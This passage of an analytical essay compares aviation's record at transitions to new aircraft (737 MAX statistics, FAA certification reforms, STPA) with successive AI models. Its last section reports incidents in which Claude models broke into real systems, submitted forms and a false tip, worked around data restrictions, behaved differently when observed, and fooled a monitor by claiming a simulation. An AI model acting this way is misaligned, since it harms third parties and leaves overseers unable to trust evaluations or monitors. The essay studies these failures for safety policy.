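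Leaving out unclassified accidents affects a ten-year average less than a single year's rate. For example, including the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025, a generation 4 aircraft, would add about 0.05 per million to that generation's 2025 rate but about 0.005 to its ten-year average.

### The missing first years

Airbus starts each curve in the generation's tenth year of service. For generation 4 that is 1997, so the A320 crashes at Bangalore, Strasbourg and Warsaw appear only in a ten-year average. The 2015 edition plotted the early years as dotted lines, with a warning that their peaks came from small numbers of flights. Omitting those years makes the chart less misleading but also removes the evidence needed to test whether new aircraft are riskier.

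Other exclusions especially affect early service. Airbus's series begins in 1958, so it omits the three Comets that broke up in flight in 1953 and 1954. If 20 Comets had averaged 1,290 flights each, the number flown by the one lost off Elba, the three losses would amount to about 116 per million flights, nearly 50 times the last figure for generation 1.

Airbus also counts only flights that carry paying passengers, cargo or mail. This leaves out the One-Eleven prototype's deep-stall crash and the fatal 707 training crashes of 1959. New aircraft make many test and training flights, so its rates understate the danger to their first crews.

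Independent evidence on early service is scarce. A contributor to Aviation Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, describes a chart from a 2014 study by the insurer Allianz. In that chart, the newest generation had a higher accident rate than the previous two generations during its first year or two, and a lower rate afterwards. Other contributors suspected that small numbers explained the early peak.

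Comparing Boeing's old and new editions is a better test. Dividing hull losses by the hull-loss rate gives the approximate number of flights, and subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives the losses and flights since 2001.

| Aircraft | Hull losses to 2001 | Rate per million flights | Hull losses, 2002 to 2025 | Approximate rate per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, in service from 1988 | 9 | 0.72 | 23 | 0.13 |
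| 737 Classic, in service from 1984 | 14 | 0.36 | 54 | 1.4 |

In 2001 the A320's accident rate was about twice the Classic's, a difference an analyst could have attributed to fly-by-wire. The A320's rate then fell by more than 80 per cent, while the Classic's roughly quadrupled as the fleet aged. Some of the A320's improvement reflects safer flying in general, and nine losses are too few to establish that it was riskier than the Classic at first. But the ranking did reverse, so an early comparison can be a poor guide to a new generation's later safety record.

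Some new types had good early records. By the end of 2001 the Boeing 777 and the 737 NG had no hull losses in Boeing's count, while the MD-11, a three-engined wide-body that was also fairly new, had 4.59 per million departures. Early risk seems to depend more on the particular design than on its newness.

### The 737 MAX at its grounding

Boeing's 2021 edition gives a rate for each series of the 737 up to the end of 2020.

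| Series | Fatal hull losses | Rate per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 53 | 0.91 |
| 737 Classic | 19 | 0.25 |
| 737 NG | 10 | 0.09 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 7.12 |

Two crashes at 7.12 per million imply about 281,000 flights. Almost all of them took place before the grounding, which lasted until late 2020.

If crashes happen at random at a constant rate, the MAX's two crashes are compatible with an expected number between 0.24 and 7.22, at 95 per cent confidence. Over 281,000 flights, that gives a true rate of between 0.9 and 26 crashes per million flights. Even the low end is almost ten times the NG's rate, and about the same as that of the original 737 of the 1960s.

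At the NG's rate, 281,000 flights would produce an average of 0.025 fatal hull losses, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 3,200. This figure overstates the evidence against the MAX, because analysts examined the MAX after it had crashed. With 30 aircraft types in service, the chance that at least one would have such a bad start by luck is still only about 1 in 100. Investigators also had physical evidence linking the two crashes.

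Sources disagree on the number of flights. The Seattle broadcaster KING 5 put it at 650,000, which would lower the rate to 3.1 per million, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Boeing's figure is probably better because it comes from airlines' own reports, but the MAX's accident rate looks far worse than the NG's with either figure.

The comparison slightly favors the older series because their averages could improve over millions of later flights. But the NG had no hull losses in its first four years.

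A rate calculated from two crashes is a weak basis for a forecast. According to DW, Jan-Arwed Richter, head of the German crash-data centre JACDEC, said another accident would have followed "in all probability" if the MAX had kept flying. Boeing's 2019 edition implies about 204,000 MAX flights by the end of 2018, and therefore about 1,070 a day in early 2019. At that pace, the chance of another crash before the end of 2019 would have been 89 per cent if the true rate was 7.12 per million, but 24 per cent if it was at the bottom of the range.

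### What a short record can show

Before Lion Air 610, the 737 MAX had made fewer than 204,000 flights, all without a fatal accident. By the rule of three, those flights were too few to rule out a rate of 15 fatal accidents per million flights, more than 150 times the 737 NG's rate.

People still read accident-free records too favourably. In January 2018 Geoffrey Thomas, in *World's Safest, Fatality Free, Commercial Jet Aircraft*, listed types without a passenger death and noted that the MAX had had no accident, though he cautioned that it had only just entered service. Four of the types on his list, the 787, A350, A320neo and CRJ700 series, have since had fatal accidents. After the Ethiopian crash, AirInsight's *Flying the MAX* (2019) used 333 days of US data, averaging 57 flights a day, to argue that the aircraft appeared as safe as other types. Those roughly 19,000 flights were too few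 to rule out a rate of 158 accidents per million flights.

Early accidents are more informative about an aircraft type's safety than an early record without accidents. Two crashes in 281,000 flights were enough to show that the 737 MAX was probably much more dangerous than the 737 NG, but 281,000 flights without a crash would not have been enough to show that it was as safe.

The redesigned MAX has made about 7 million flights without a fatal hull loss, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.42 per million flights, five times the NG's. Boeing's 2026 edition gives the MAX a lifetime rate of 0.27, the same as the Classic's, but that figure combines flights from before and after the redesign.

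A generation builds up flights faster than a single type does, but still too slowly to inform early decisions. A new generation would have to make about 21 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse than generation 3 is today. The A320 family had made about 12.5 million by the end of 2001, its fourteenth year in service.

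## How aviation tries to forecast a transition now, 2020 to 2026

A new airliner needs tens of millions of flights before its accident record can show that it is safe, so engineers and regulators have to look for its hazards in advance. After the 737 MAX crashes, the United States changed what manufacturers must disclose and which assumptions they must justify. Researchers have also developed methods for finding hazards in how systems and people interact, not only in parts that break.

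### The 2020 Act

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to speed up certification and delegate more of it to manufacturers, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for Congress. Congress repealed two of those provisions in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020).

Several of its requirements describe MCAS almost exactly. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that changes the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. It must also disclose any handling fault that would break the rules without software to correct it. The manufacturer must update the FAA if the design changes, and the FAA must check at several stages whether a system has become novel since the last review. The flight manuals must describe the system and explain what to do if it malfunctions.

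These duties apply regardless of how dangerous the manufacturer thinks the system is, which matters because Boeing had rated the hazard of an unwanted MCAS activation too low. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose other failures, but only those they have recognised as potentially hazardous or catastrophic, so an unfamiliar danger elsewhere in the aircraft could still go undisclosed. The maximum penalty for knowingly withholding information is $1 million per violation. Boeing would reportedly have owed Southwest the same amount for each MAX if pilots had needed simulator training.

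The Act requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating its approval, unless the FAA considers the task routine. For each significant change to an existing airliner, the manufacturer must analyse how failures would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot reaction times. The FAA's guidance must ensure a proper review of any change whose failure could be "major" or worse, which would have included MCAS. Manufacturers may not offer customers financial incentives tied to pilot training before the FAA has decided how much training pilots need.

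The Act lets a manufacturer use test data, analysis or "other technical validation methods" to show that the pilot reaction times it assumes are realistic, so it does not necessarily have to surprise ordinary airline crews in a simulator. The ban on approving aircraft without such support takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations based on an expert review.

### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

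The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised criteria that dated from 1970, when an airliner's systems were much less connected. Separate rules had covered flight controls, engines and thrust reversers, so a hazard involving more than one of them could be missed. The new rule, in force since 26 September 2024, makes the criteria more consistent and requires manufacturers to work out how a failed system could affect the strength of the aircraft's structure.

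The rule mainly targets hidden ("latent") failures. Earlier US rules did not prevent the FAA from approving an aircraft in which one hidden fault and one further failure were enough to cause a crash.

Suppose a backup valve fails silently once in a million hours on average, and mechanics check it every 10,000 hours. The average chance that it has already failed is 0.005. If the main valve fails once in ten million hours, the risk of losing both is:

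10^-7 × 0.005 = 5 × 10^-10 per hour

This is half the limit for a catastrophic failure, so the design passes the older test. But the chance that the backup has failed reaches 1 in 100 just before each check, and the new rule caps it at 1 in 1,000, so the airline would have to check the valve every 1,000 hours. Manufacturers must now list such checks among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks.

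The rule would not have stopped MCAS, because a single false reading could activate the system. The guidance published with the rule is more relevant. It responds to an NTSB recommendation, made after the Boeing 787 battery fires, that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology.

The rule on latent failures took many years to adopt, even though most experts wanted it. An advisory group completed its recommendations in May 2010, EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed more than four years later. The rule also addresses 1999 NTSB recommendations about rudders and jammed flight controls. It will mostly affect future designs.

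### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA approved the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026 and the largest, the MAX 10, on 20 October. Both approvals amended the 737's type certificate. In its statement on the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) said it had itself performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting.

Centre for Aviation's *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7* (2026) lists required improvements to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes the long wait for approval to the requirements of the new law. AirInsight's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7; Crucial for Boeing* identifies the anti-ice system as the long-standing obstacle, because it could overheat the engine inlet and weaken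 the structure around it. Both explanations can be true, but only the first describes a delay caused by regulation, because the anti-ice problem was a hazard that engineers had to fix.

The FAA certified the MAX 10 nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that it is the first airliner approved under the Act's full requirements. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights, totaling more than 2,000 hours (Boeing, 2026). By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a particular failure can show only that the failure happens less than about 1.5 times per 1,000 hours. The case for the aircraft's safety therefore still rests on analysis and on the record of earlier 737s.

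The Act originally barred the FAA from approving an airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were not ready in time. That month, Congress lifted the ban and instead required narrower changes to every MAX, with deadlines that run from the MAX 10's approval. According to Ryan, newly certificated 737s must have the changes from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The changes include a system to deal with false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. False stall warnings distracted the crews in both MAX crashes, but the last aircraft may not have the changes until 11 years after the first crash, Lion Air 610.

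The FAA has also returned some certification work to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for new 787s in 2022, because of concerns about production quality. For eight months, Boeing and FAA inspectors both issued certificates, and the agency found their results comparable. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Boeing regained its full authority on 20 July 2026. The comparison is useful evidence about Boeing's ability to check that an aircraft matches its approved design, but not about how well Boeing finds hazards in the design.

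### Software that US airlines would not install

Weeks before the MAX 10's approval, the FAA had to decide whether a software fault made the aircraft unsafe. If pilots change the path stored in the flight management system after a missed approach (an abandoned landing), the autopilot can switch from vertical navigation to a simpler way of controlling pitch. The Canadian airline WestJet encountered the fault in November 2024, and Boeing described it in a bulletin to airlines in August 2026.

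On 2 October an FAA panel ruled that the fault was not a safety concern "because pilots retain full control of the aircraft" and the cockpit indications are clear. Johnsson (2026), in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*, adds that Boeing would tell airlines how to recognise and respond to the fault.

US airlines had been more cautious and kept a version of the software released nearly a decade earlier. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that they had avoided the newer software for years because of this and other glitches. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 both need the newer software, so airlines that buy them will not be able to keep the older version.

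The FAA's ruling is reasonable on control, because this fault leaves the pilots free to fly the aircraft, whereas MCAS moved the tailplane against them. The claim about clear indications is less certain. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study were sometimes slow to notice changes on their displays, and a crew that has just abandoned a landing is busy and close to the ground. A trial with unsuspecting airline crews would be the best test.

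The airlines' choice was also sensible, since they knew the older software's faults and how to work around them. But it meant the newer version was used less on US routes, so its remaining faults had fewer chances to appear before the new aircraft depended on it.

### Listing the changes ahead

The Future Aviation Safety Team is a group of mainly European and US specialists that dates from the late 1990s. It starts its forecasts from a catalogue of "areas of change", which are developments inside or outside aviation that could affect safety. Examples include greater reliance on automation, new kinds of aircraft and a shortage of experienced staff.

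To study a proposed technology, analysts choose the areas of change likely to matter during its working life. They then imagine how these changes could combine with one another and with the technology to create a hazard or weaken an existing safeguard. Finally, they rank the hazards and decide what signs to watch for. For example, if an airline buys aircraft that rarely need hand flying while its experienced pilots are retiring, its crews may lack the skill to take over when the automation fails, although each change looks manageable on its own.

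The method can find combinations that an analysis of one aircraft would miss. But it does not produce a probability, and its successes are hard to judge because a catalogue this broad will contain something related to almost any later accident. "Reliance on automation", for example, covers both Air France 447 and the MAX, but an engineer would not have known from that entry to examine the pitot probes or MCAS. The method is therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for approving a design.

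### STPA on a trim system

Nancy Leveson, who had tested separately written programs with John Knight, developed a more detailed method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of control. A person or computer can cause an accident by giving an unsafe command, even if every part works as designed. The National Academies cite Leveson's related argument that nobody can judge whether software is safe without considering where and how people will use it.

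An analysis has four steps. Take software that trims an airliner nose-down when the angle of attack becomes too large:

1. Analysts define the losses and hazards. Here the loss is a fatal crash, and the hazard is a tailplane so far out of position that the elevators cannot hold the nose up.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The pilots and the software both command the tailplane. The software relies on an angle-of-attack sensor, and the pilots rely on their displays, the trim wheel and the feel of the column.
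3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could lead to each unsafe command, and write requirements to prevent it.

For the nose-down command, the third step gives these results.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software does nothing as the aircraft nears a stall |
| Given when not needed | The software trims nose-down at a normal angle of attack |
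| Given at the wrong time | The software trims again before the pilot has corrected the last movement |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The tailplane moves beyond what the elevators can counter |

In the fourth step, analysts would ask why the software might trim at a normal angle. One answer is a false sensor reading, which a fault tree would probably include too. The analysts would also ask why the software might trim again too early. Its designers could have assumed that pilots always return the tailplane to its proper position within five seconds, which can be wrong even when no part breaks. The same false reading could set off a stall warning, so the analysts would have to consider what the pilots believed was happening.

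The resulting requirements might be to compare two sensors, limit the number of activations and leave the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. Boeing's redesign of MCAS did all three. But this example is easy to construct after two crashes, and it does not prove that a team using STPA in 2012 would have found the same problems.

The better evidence comes from comparisons on other systems. Leveson and John Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that STPA found the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failed part. In some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. Those cases are the most persuasive because they reduce the problem of hindsight. Still, Leveson and Thomas promote the method, and a longer list of scenarios may include many that would never happen. The results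 also depend on the analysts, because a team that leaves a sensor or a maintenance worker out of the control diagram will miss the hazards that involve them.

### Electric engines and data from service

The FAA uses special conditions to adapt its rules to new technology. For an electric engine such as Safran's, the FAA and the applicant review the existing engine rules, keep the requirements that still make sense, replace those that depend on burning fuel, and add new ones for high voltage and current. Safran's proposed special condition contains a long list of substitute requirements, according to the National Academies.

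This process makes engineers write down the assumptions about engines behind the old rules. It cannot give them experience with a new engine, so regulators also need to learn from the engine's early flights. The National Academies recommend planning for that during design, because adding a recording function to flight-critical software after approval is expensive.

The AW609 is a tilt-rotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The FAA's proposed criteria require it to keep an adequate reserve of control power throughout the change between helicopter and aeroplane flight, and the manufacturer has to measure that reserve to gain approval. If the aircraft also records the reserve in service, analysts can see, before anyone loses control, whether ordinary flights come closer to the limit than the tests did.

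Most flight-data programmes today look for readings above or below a set limit. This works well for known hazards, such as approaching a runway too fast, but someone must choose the limit in advance. Statistical methods can instead flag flights that differ from the rest for no obvious reason. The National Academies found little public research on how well these methods work in aviation, partly because airlines' data are sensitive and rarely available to researchers.

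The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers run safety management systems, which collect confidential reports from employees and feedback from airlines and pilots on whether design assumptions still hold. The agency issued its rule, *Safety Management Systems*, in April 2024. Such a system would have given the Boeing employee who worried in 2016 about repeated MCAS activations another way to raise the concern, and the FAA would have received a summary of reports at least twice a year.

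### Flight rules without a method

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation—Report 2* (2024) concludes that new safety concerns always emerge, however careful the approval process is. Even fairly small changes to sound aircraft have produced surprises, and a transformative change may have gaps that nobody can detect until the aircraft is in service.

The National Academies report's most serious finding is the lack of a systematic, rigorous and well-documented method for identifying the risks of new flight rules, which determine how aircraft share the sky, especially when the change is too great to extrapolate from today's traffic. By contrast, engineers have established methods for analysing how a machine can fail.

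Current rules rely on a pilot aboard to look out of the window and avoid other aircraft. A remotely flown air taxi needs another way to avoid them. It may also share low altitudes with delivery drones and ambulance helicopters. Two companies could each propose routes that are safe on their own but conflict when both are in use. Each expert group that has studied such proposals had to develop its own measures and methods. The National Academies asked Congress to support basic research on the problem.

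The FAA's structure makes this harder. Separate offices approve aircraft, pilots, operators and flight rules, so no single office is responsible for a proposal that moves a task from the pilot to a computer on the ground. The National Academies recommended giving some officials authority across these offices. They also wanted standards that set the required performance without prescribing the equipment. Navigation already has such standards. In 1996 Alaska Airlines began flying a curved approach through the mountains around Juneau under a standard based on how accurately an aircraft could follow its path.

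### The cost of waiting

Manufacturers argue that demanding or outdated rules can keep safer designs out of service. The National Academies' evidence partly supports them. In 2001 the FAA first certified a system that uses sensors to show pilots the runway in poor visibility. But the flight rules still required pilots to see the runway with their own eyes before landing, and the FAA took until December 2016 to publish a general rule allowing them to rely on the system instead.

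New operators can also struggle to collect the evidence they need. In 2021 a charter company asked the FAA to let it carry commercial cargo in a highly automated aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. It argued that test flights without paying customers would cost too much and might not represent normal operations. The FAA refused in 2022 and required the company to gather its data outside commercial service. The company's concern about realism was reasonable, but approval would have meant using commercial flights to find out whether the aircraft was safe enough for commercial service.

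A rough calculation can compare the accidents a stricter review prevents with those it causes by delaying a safer aircraft. Suppose a new design would make a million flights a year and cut the fatal accident rate from 0.14 to 0.04 per million flights, the difference between Airbus's third and fourth generations. Each year of delay would then lead to an average of 0.1 additional fatal accidents. The MAX had two fatal accidents within its first 300,000 flights. A stricter review that prevented two such crashes would reduce total accidents as long as it delayed the design by less than 20 years. If only one new design in ten has a hidden fault that serious, the break-even delay falls to two years per design.

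The answer therefore depends on how often new designs contain a serious fault that a stricter review would find, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The industry's case is strongest when the new design is clearly safer than what it replaces. It is weaker for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which are versions of an aircraft already in service. Even there, delay had a downside, because the deadlines for improving the whole MAX fleet did not start until the FAA approved the MAX 10.

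### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning is particularly hard to certify. For the most critical software, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements. But a neural network that recognises runways learns from example images, which set the values of thousands or millions of numbers. No line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a wet runway at dusk", so conventional checks of the code reveal little about what the network will do.

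EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work in a team with one, and level 3 systems act much more independently. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels, and only models that have finished training and stay fixed after approval. In November 2025 EASA proposed similar formal specifications, which would require manufacturers to show, among other things, that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

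The FAA's 2024 roadmap makes a similar distinction between "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, and "learning" systems, which keep changing. The FAA favours starting with uses where a mistake would do little harm and moving gradually to more critical ones. Neither agency's 2024 document provides an established route for approving an airliner controlled by a system that keeps learning in flight. Such a system could behave differently from the one the regulator tested, and two aircraft of the same type could start to behave differently from each other.

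Engineers can use a fixed network more safely by checking its output with conventional software. Suppose a network misjudges the runway's position once in 1,000 landings, and a monitor using satellite navigation misses one such error in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in ten million landings. An error in the airport's surveyed position could affect both, if engineers had used the same survey to label the training images, whereas fog would affect only the network. The approach also works only where conventional software can recognise a wrong answer. Satellite navigation can be used to check a runway's position, for example, but not whether an object on it is a shadow or a truck.

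## Where the precedent holds and fails for successive AI models

Regulators can approve a neural network for one job in an aircraft if it stays fixed after training and conventional software can check its output. The general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and software agents seldom meet either condition, because developers replace them every few months and people use them for almost any task. Many writers on AI safety have still looked to aviation for guidance, but most have studied how it manages a mature technology, and few have studied its transitions to new ones.

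### What AI writers have borrowed

In 2020 Will Hunt studied aviation for a research centre at Berkeley to see whether competition would push companies to adopt AI before it was safe. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), Hunt found that the industry used AI for jobs such as predictive maintenance and route planning but kept it away from flight control. He saw little evidence that competitive pressure would override safety. The 737 MAX, which Boeing launched under pressure from Airbus, fits that view poorly, although its MCAS software was not AI.

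The AI Incident Database follows the example of the NTSB's public accident records. McGregor (2020) describes it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* as a searchable collection of more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, which engineers can check before releasing a product. Its third entry covers the MAX crashes. Specialists investigate an air accident at length before the NTSB publishes its findings, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no such investigators.

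Other authors want AI companies to copy aviation's reporting schemes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's confidential scheme, ASRS, as a way to encourage reports. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should learn from near misses and workarounds before a severe failure forces them to. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), forecasting incidents is established practice in aviation, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on aviation software, among other fields, for rules on safety documentation and liability.

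Aviation usually appeals as a model for AI because of its present safety record. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. MIT's *Stratospheric safety standards*, on regulating AI in health care, starts from a similar figure. These figures come from an industry that has had more than 70 years to learn about jets. Its reporting schemes came decades after the Comet and did not prevent the Lion Air 610 crash. In an opinion piece for Breaking Defense, Michael O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight-test engineer, comes closer to the problem of transitions by drawing lessons for AI from the often lethal history of testing new aircraft.

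### Old records and new abilities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several accounts of failures that resemble those at aviation's transitions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites and servers, including some websites belonging to US government agencies. Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

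A model that can only write text cannot submit a form, so its clean record is no evidence of how a successor that can use a web browser will behave. The record of Boeing's speed trim system was a similarly poor guide to MCAS.

An older weakness can also become more dangerous when a model gains new abilities, much as false sensor readings became deadly on the MAX. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had seen milder forms of the underlying behaviour in earlier models, which tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing a task and to keep trying even when this could cause harm. It concluded that the incidents were a known kind of failure whose consequences could be more severe than it had thought.

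Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1, a minor update by its name, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The version number did not guarantee that the change would be an improvement. Trends across earlier models are not much more reliable. The tendency to misread evidence had generally declined across Anthropic's released models, yet Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of such behaviour.

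People also supervised the models less effectively than the exercises assumed. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, with no human replies between their steps. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August or later. Boeing had counted on pilots to contain a fault within seconds, whereas nobody was in a position to intervene in these runs.

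### Where the comparison breaks down

Airbus's four generations of jets entered service over 36 years, whereas Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and by September was comparing Mythos 5 with two newer models. Slow lessons are still useful in aviation because the aircraft stay in service. The FAA made damage tolerance a rule 24 years after the Elba crash, and it still protected metal airliners for decades. An AI rule that took as long would cover models that nobody used any more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks.

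Aircraft designers also benefit from stable physics. Metal fatigue follows the same laws in every aluminium fuselage, so research on the Comet helped engineers understand the Boeing 707. An AI model's behaviour emerges from training on examples and rewards, and engineers don't specify most of it in advance. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single root cause, although adding training on good conduct appeared to reduce the problem. The contrast is weaker for accidents involving pilots, whose behaviour nobody specifies either, but pilots change far less between aircraft than AI models can between versions.

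When McGregor introduced his database, he also noted that air accidents "share a well-defined operational context", while people can apply AI to anything. Engineers begin a system safety assessment by listing what an aircraft has to do, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose model. AI also has no natural unit like the flight for calculating a failure rate.

Anthropic's searches for incidents show how much an incident rate depends on the unit chosen. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of runs, in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which Claude broke into real systems, or about 1 in 23,500 if each run left one transcript. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds raised the total to seven, or 1 in 69 million. In the simulation, which combined an open connection with a task that had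 no permitted solution, the rate for Mythos 5 was 80 per cent. All three rates describe similar behaviour, so an analyst could pick one to reassure or alarm the public.

Copies of an AI model also share flaws more completely than aircraft of the same design do. Comet cabins built to the same drawings had very different fatigue lives, so the weakest gave some warning about the rest, whereas copies of a model have identical weights. In Anthropic's incident with Claude Opus 4.7, four separate runs attacked the same real company. Aviation faced the problem of identical copies sharing a flaw in the A320 software recall of 2025. Adding a second AI system as a check may not help if it makes the same mistake as the first. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was a simulation.

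Testing is also less reliable for AI models because a model may behave differently when it is observed. De Havilland's test section misled engineers because they had overloaded it, a problem that did not depend on the metal detecting a test. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists "shaping an evaluation" among the ways a model can work against its user. In the company's simulations, newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result does not show what they would do in a real setting.

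Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 1 run in 100 otherwise. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. Repeating the same tests will make them more confident in this figure but won't correct it.

AI has no common accident investigator. National agencies investigate air crashes by law, whether or not the manufacturer consents. Anthropic signed a contract with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the cybersecurity incidents. METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. This is a substantial concession, but it depends on Anthropic's consent. There is a strong case for outside scrutiny because first accounts can be wrong. In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures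 and a sincere belief that the targets were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September after a fuller analysis.

### Advantages that aviation lacks

AI developers can easily rerun an accident under different conditions, whereas investigators could not put the crew of Air France 447 back in the cockpit at 2:10:05 with a clearer display. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

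A widely used model is also exposed to more situations in a day than a new airliner is in years, which should reveal its faults sooner. That helps only if someone notices them, and a wrong action by software may look like ordinary activity in a way that a plane crash does not. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia on 18 July, while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic published its account of such actions 12 weeks later.

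When a developer finds a fault in a model that runs on its own servers, it can restrict or replace the model for every user at once, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. The developer cannot do this for models that people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done to other people's systems.

### How fast each field gathers evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs conducted by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 per cent, so a few dozen runs were enough to show that the problem was common under those conditions.

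If a failure occurs in one use in five, a tester needs 14 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.8^14 is about 0.04. If it occurs once in ten million uses, the same chance requires about 30 million attempts, by the rule of three. We assume that the fleet of a new airliner makes 1,070 flights a day, as the whole MAX fleet did in early 2019, and that an AI model performs 10 million tasks a day.

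| Failure rate | New airliner | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 uses | 14 test flights, perhaps two weeks | 14 runs at the same time, about a day |
| 1 in 10 million uses | 77 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million uses, when people notice only 1 per cent of failures | Does not apply, because crashes are obvious | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 million high-stakes uses | 77 years, because every flight is high-stakes | 82 years, if 1 task in 10,000 is high-stakes |

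The daily number of AI tasks and the shares in the last two rows are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. AI developers can learn very quickly about common failures, and about rare ones that are visible and can happen in any task. They lose this advantage with rare disasters in the small share of work where a mistake could be catastrophic. Even 300 days may be too long, since the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

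Aviation engineers cannot wait 77 years either, so they combine the failure rates of separate parts and compare a new design with similar old ones. Neither method works well for an AI model, because nobody can divide its behaviour into parts or measure how closely it resembles its predecessor.

Finding common failures quickly also depends on choosing the right test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and expects other gaps remain.

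### What the law requires companies to report

US aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or any of a list of serious incidents, including flight-control malfunctions and fires in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots and mechanics can report lesser problems through ASRS.

The new state laws on AI allow more time and cover less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

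The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it, but only if someone is injured or killed. No actual harm is required if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The actions Anthropic disclosed in October would probably fall outside all of these categories. The company published them voluntarily, and under the same law another developer could have kept similar cases private.

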